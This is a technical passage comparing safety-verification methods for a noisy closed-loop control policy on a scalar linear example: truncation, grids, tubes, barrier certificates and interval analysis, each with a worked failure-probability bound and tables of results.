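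By the union bound, these sums can only overestimate the failure probability. They overestimate it very little here, because a state that has just crossed 1 has only a small chance of still being unsafe at the next step.

### Truncation

If the noise stays within k standard deviations, a set of radius r around zero grows or shrinks according to

r' = 0.9r + 0.1kσ

Starting from 0.1, the radius after t steps is 0.1 · 0.9ᵗ + kσ(1 − 0.9ᵗ). Since 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.00515, the radius after 50 steps is 0.0005 + 0.9948kσ. The set stays safe only if kσ is at most about 1.0046.

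For σ = 0.2, k = 5 gives a radius of 0.995. The tail mass is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so the failure probability is at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The largest k that keeps the set safe is about 5.02, which lowers the bound only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For σ = 0.5, the largest safe k is about 2. The tail mass is then 0.0455 per step, and the bound is 1 − 0.9545⁵⁰ = 0.90, although the policy's actual failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁶.

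Truncation can only use a k of about 1/σ, but the unsafe set is 4.4/σ standard deviations of the accumulated noise away. The factor of 4.4 arises because truncation adds up the noise as if every sample were extreme and in the same direction. Since Gaussian tails fall off so quickly, this moderate error in distance leads to a very large error in probability.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a two-dimensional linear system that multiplies the state by −0.93 at every step. For 15 steps and a failure probability of 0.001, their formulas give a radius of 6.4 when they use the whole noise distribution and 26 when they truncate it. All 5,000 simulated trajectories stayed within the smaller radius.

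### Actuator limits

If the analysis uses only the actuator limits, the sure reachable set touches the unsafe set at step 9 with clipping and step 10 with tanh, regardless of the controller. Its radius after 50 steps is 5.1.

Combining truncation with clipping or tanh gives

r' = r + 0.1 · clip(kσ − r) or r' = r + 0.1 · tanh(kσ − r)

For σ = 0.5 and k = 5, kσ is 2.5. Without actuator limits, the set's radius after steps 1 to 5 is 0.34, 0.56, 0.75, 0.93 and 1.08, so the set becomes unsafe at step 5. Clipping delays this to step 9, and tanh delays it to step 10.

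Neither clipping nor tanh changes where the radius stops growing. It stops when the largest outward action is zero, which happens at r = kσ with or without limits, because clip(0) and tanh(0) are both zero. When kσ = 1, clipping never affects the outward action, because kσ − r is at most 0.9. With tanh, the radius after 50 steps is still 0.995 to three decimal places. The usable k therefore hardly changes, and neither does the failure bound that depends on it.

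### Grids and tubes

A grid analysis assumes the worst position within the region at every step, which adds a shift of up to the region's width h each time. The feedback shrinks earlier shifts by a tenth at each step, so the total shift stays below 10h.

With h = 0.02, the grid has 100 safe regions, and the shifts and the starting offset together contribute at most 0.2. The system can therefore fail only if the accumulated noise contributes at least 0.8. For σ = 0.5, that is 7.0 standard deviations, and the probability is 3.1 × 10⁻¹² at one step and at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over all 50 steps. For σ = 0.2, the same calculation gives 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. With h = 0.1, the shifts alone could contribute almost 0.9, so this estimate is no longer useful. An interval Markov decision process can give somewhat looser bounds than these figures, because it bounds each transition probability separately.

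A tube around the noise-free trajectory needs no grid. With an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁶, it bounds the state within 0.39 of zero for σ = 0.2 and within 0.83 for σ = 0.5.

The calculation also works in reverse. To fail, the noise must carry the state at least 0.9 from the noise-free trajectory. For σ = 0.5, the variance Ψ of the accumulated noise is at most 0.0132, so the failure probability is at most

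50 · 2 exp(−0.9²/(2Ψ)) = 4.3 × 10⁻¹²

For σ = 0.2, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸². The union bound adds little looseness here, although Liu and colleagues warn that it can be conservative over long horizons. Most of the looseness comes from assuming that the noise-free state is always 0.1 from zero, when it actually decays.

### Barrier certificates

The quality of a barrier certificate depends mostly on the choice of the function B. With B = x² and σ = 0.5, the expected value of B rises by at most 0.0025 per step. It starts at no more than 0.01, so the failure probability is at most

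0.01 + 50 × 0.0025 = 0.135

*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives a bound of the same form for continuous-time systems that switch between several dynamics. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses the discrete-time version and searches for a function whose starting value and increase per step are as small as possible.

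B = exp(38x²) gives a far better result. If the next state has mean 0.9x and standard deviation s = 0.05, then

E[exp(cx'²)] = exp(0.81cx²/(1 − 2cs²)) / √(1 − 2cs²)

With c = 38, 1 − 2cs² is exactly 0.81, so the right-hand side is B(x)/0.9. The expected value of B therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, or 194 over 50 steps. B is at most exp(0.38) at the start and at least exp(38) in the unsafe set, so the failure probability is at most

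194 · exp(0.38 − 38) = 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵

This bound covers the whole trajectory, because multiplying B by 0.9ᵗ produces a supermartingale. It is only about 90 times the true value.

A certificate's failure bound is at least the largest starting value of B divided by its smallest unsafe value. For x², this ratio is 1/100, so the bound cannot fall below 0.01 however the noise is analysed. For exp(38x²), the ratio is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Liu and colleagues explain the corresponding difference for tubes by noting that a quadratic function uses only the second moment of the deviation, while an exponential function captures moments of every order.

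A steeper function exp(cx²) is not always better. The value c = 38 is one over twice the long-run variance of the state, so exp(38x²) grows exactly as fast as the Gaussian density of the state falls. With a larger c, the growth factor increases with |x| instead of staying constant.

The bound also depends on how B is allowed to increase. If the analyst allows only a constant increase per step, as with x², the constant has to cover states near the edge of the safe set, where exp(38x²) can rise by 11% of its unsafe value in one step. The bound over 50 steps then exceeds 1. With a slightly smaller exponent, a constant increase is enough, because B falls on average near the edge and rises only near zero, where it is small.

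The table shows the bounds for σ = 0.5 over two horizons.

| B | Allowed increase per step | Failure bound, 50 steps | Failure bound, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0025 | 0.135 | None below 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.00013 | 0.0064 | 0.13 |
| exp(30x²) | 0.10 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| exp(38x²) | Factor of 1/0.9 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | None below 1 |
| True probability | | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) also lets the bound on the expected value depend on the state. It reports tighter probability bounds in practice than an earlier method based on exponential barrier functions.

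A steep function is harder to check when B is a neural network. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) addresses this problem for reach-avoid certificates, which must rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe ones. In the example, these sets are 0.9 apart, so a success probability of ρ = 0.999999 means the Lipschitz constant must be at least 1.1 million, which would require an extremely fine grid of checks.

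Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant to ln(10⁶)/0.9, or about 15. The logarithm makes the condition on the expected value somewhat harder to satisfy, but they found that the smaller Lipschitz constant more than compensated. They verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999% for noise with bounded support.

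### A softmax policy with three actions

For the softmax calculation, suppose instead that the policy chooses among the actions −1, 0 and 1, with logits 1.5x, 0 and −1.5x. Near x = 0, the average action is approximately −x, as it is for the Gaussian policy. With u = exp(1.5x), the probability of pushing right (action 1) is 1/(1 + u + u²).

Every action moves the state by a multiple of 0.1, so the 3⁵⁰ action sequences from x = 0 pass through only 21 states (−1, −0.9, …, 0.9, 1) up to and including the moment of failure.

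The system cannot fail in fewer than ten steps. To reach 1 in exactly ten, it has to push right every time, and the probabilities of doing so are

0.333, 0.285, 0.240, 0.199, 0.163, 0.132, 0.105, 0.083, 0.065, 0.051

Their product is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. By symmetry, the probability of reaching −1 is the same, so the system fails within ten steps with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁹.

The system fails at step 11 only if it takes action 0 exactly once on the way. It can do this in any of the ten states from 0 to 0.9, or their mirror images. The probabilities of action 0 in these ten states add up to 2.78, so the probability of failing at step 11 is 2.78 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. There are too many paths to failure at later steps to list, but value iteration over the 19 safe states needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications for 50 steps and gives a total failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

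This figure is much higher than the one for either Gaussian policy because the softmax policy is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.82 in its action at x = 0. The figure is exact apart from rounding because the calculation starts from a single state, whereas Bacci and Parker's method starts from a region.

### Looseness from the noise and from interval arithmetic

The truncation bounds above are loose only because of how they treat the noise. Their sets are exact for noise within k standard deviations, because the calculation uses the fact that the mean action falls as the state rises. A simple interval calculation ignores this. For states in [−r, r], it finds that the mean action also lies in [−r, r], and then combines the highest state with the highest action:

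r' = r + 0.1(r + kσ) = 1.1r + 0.1kσ

The factor of 0.9 has become 1.1, so the radius diverges. With kσ = 1, the set becomes unsafe at step 7 and has a radius of 128 after 50 steps.

Setting σ to zero isolates this error. The true state then never leaves [−0.1, 0.1], but the interval calculation gives a radius of 0.1 · 1.1ᵗ, which exceeds 1 at step 25. Lowering the noise or choosing a better k can't fix this.

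In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) study a two-dimensional linear system that is stable even without control and converges faster with feedback. They look for a rectangle around zero that the system cannot leave. An analysis that uses only the controller's output range cannot certify any such rectangle. Bounding the controller separately on each side of the rectangle makes it possible to certify rectangles whose first side is between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the second. Substituting the controller's formula raises the upper limit of this ratio to 2.5.

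Splitting the set into abstract states also reduces the error. In a region of width h, the mean action can vary by at most h, so the radius follows r' = 0.9r + 0.1h + 0.1kσ and approaches kσ + h. To keep the set safe for σ = 0.2, the analyst has to lower k slightly, which raises the failure bound from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ with regions of width 0.02, and to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with regions of width 0.1.

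A network verifier can avoid splitting if its linear bounds preserve the relationship between state and action. The example's network computes the mean as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Over [−r, r], a valid lower bound on ReLU(x) is αx for any α between 0 and 1. If the verifier uses this line, the chord as an upper bound on ReLU(−x), and the mirror image for the other side of the set, the radius follows

r' = (1 − 0.1α)r + 0.1kσ

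With α = 1, this is the exact factor of 0.9. With α = 0, the feedback disappears, and for kσ = 1 the set becomes unsafe at step 9. Both choices are sound, so whether the proof succeeds depends on how α is set in the verifier.

### Results side by side

The table gives the results for 50 steps. A failure bound of 1 means the method proves nothing. The tube radii are for a failure budget of 10⁻⁶, with those for σ = 0.2 listed first.

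| Method | Reachable radius | Failure bound, σ = 0.2 | Failure bound, σ = 0.5 | Main cause of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian support | Infinite | 1 | 1 | Every action is possible |
| Clipping or tanh alone | 5.1 | 1 | 1 | The set ignores the policy |
| Truncation (k = 5 and k = 2) | 0.995 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | All noise is extreme and in one direction |
| Truncation with clipping or tanh | 0.995 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | Same as truncation |
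| Truncation, action treated as independent of state | 128 | 1 | 1 | Interval arithmetic loses the feedback |
| Grid, regions of width 0.02 | No set computed | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Worst position in each region |
| Tube | 0.39 and 0.83 | 3 × 10⁻⁸² | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | Noise-free state fixed at its worst value |
| Certificate x² | No set computed | 0.03 | 0.135 | B rises too slowly towards the unsafe set |
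| Certificate exp(cx²) | No set computed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Growth of B compounds over time |
| Softmax, three actions, start at 0 | 5.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ (no σ) | Same | None |
| True probability, Gaussian policy | Infinite | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | None |

The exponential certificate uses c = 237.5 for σ = 0.2 and c = 38 for σ = 0.5. Probabilities this small have no practical meaning, since errors in the model or the random number generator would matter far more, but they show how much margin each method has for a harder problem. Truncation does not meet a failure budget of 10⁻⁶ at either noise level, while the grid, the tube and the exponential certificate meet it easily.

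### Changing the noise level

Truncation is very sensitive to σ, because the largest safe k is about 1/σ and the tail mass depends exponentially on k. The bound from x² changes much more slowly with σ.

| σ | Truncation with the best k | Certificate x² | Certificate exp(cx²), c = 9.5/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰⁷ |
| 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
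| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.016 |

Truncation gives a far better bound than x² at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, but a worse one at σ = 0.5. It is probably the best choice at σ = 0.1, because its bound is far below any realistic limit on the failure probability and it needs no search for a certificate. At σ = 1, even the exponential certificate gives a bound about 30 times too high, since the true failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴.

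### Changing the feedback gain

Suppose the mean action is −gx instead of −x, so that the closed loop multiplies the state by 1 − 0.1g. The truncated radius then approaches kσ/g. Truncation performs worst when feedback is weak, because the worst-case disturbances add up almost without damping.

With g = 0 and σ = 0.2, the radius after 50 steps is 0.1 + k. The set is safe only if k is below 0.9, and for such k the failure bound is practically 1. But the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the true failure probability is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tube still gives a useful bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

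Strong feedback has the opposite effect. With g = 5 and σ = 0.5, truncation can use k = 10, and its failure bound falls from 0.90 to 7.6 × 10⁻²², ignoring the actuator limits. But interval arithmetic that treats the action as independent of the state gets worse as the controller gets better at correcting errors. It multiplies the radius by 1.5 instead of 1.1, and even without noise, its set becomes unsafe at step 6 instead of step 25.

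### Changing the horizon

For σ = 0.2 and k = 5, the truncated radius never reaches 1, so each additional step adds only 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure bound, which is 0.0029 after 5,000 steps. The tube's bound also grows in proportion to the horizon, as the true probability does once the starting state no longer matters.

Bounds from certificates can deteriorate much faster. For σ = 0.5, the bound from x² reaches 1 after 396 steps. The bound from exp(38x²) is the best at 50 steps but reaches 1 after 357, because a factor of 1/0.9 compounds at each step. The bound from the slightly flatter exp(30x²) stays below 1 for far longer, so the best certificate depends on the horizon.

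The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that infinite-horizon guarantees from control barrier functions with the supermartingale property require noise that vanishes at the system's equilibrium. The noise in the example does not vanish there.

### Changing the dimension

Now suppose there are n independent copies of the system, and the combined state is unsafe when its Euclidean length is at least 1. Take n = 4 and σ = 0.2. Truncating each noise component separately allows all four coordinates to be extreme at once, so each must stay within 0.5. This limits k to about 2.5 and gives a failure bound of 0.92. Truncating the length of the noise vector at 5σ instead gives a bound of 0.0025, so the shape of the truncated set, which matters little in one dimension, determines here whether the bound is useful.

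The exponential certificate also weakens as the number of dimensions grows, because each dimension contributes its own factor of 1/0.9 per step. For σ = 0.5, its bound rises from 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ in one dimension to 2 × 10⁻⁷ in four, and in seven or more dimensions it proves nothing. A flatter function would again give a tighter bound.

The main problem for grids and softmax policies is the amount of computation. A grid with regions of width 0.02 has 100 regions in one dimension and 100 million in four. Four copies of the softmax policy have 81 joint actions and 194,481 grid states. A computer can still handle this, but each further dimension multiplies the number of states by 21.

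### Why the example does not rank the methods

Results on one scalar linear system do not establish a general ranking of the methods, and this system favours some of them. Its noise has the same size in every state, and its closed loop has a known contraction factor of 0.9. The tube depends on that factor, and the exponential certificate works so well because the state's long-run distribution is exactly Gaussian. With a trained network, the closed loop usually has neither a simple contraction factor nor a known long-run distribution.

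Moussa and colleagues compare two closely related concentration bounds for linear systems with random dynamics. One uses the worst case over the uncertain dynamics, while the other uses an average but allows for heavier tails. Which is tighter depends on the required probability level. Jafarpour and colleagues compare several ways of enclosing a nonlinear function in intervals on a small example, and conclude that most of them have no general ranking.
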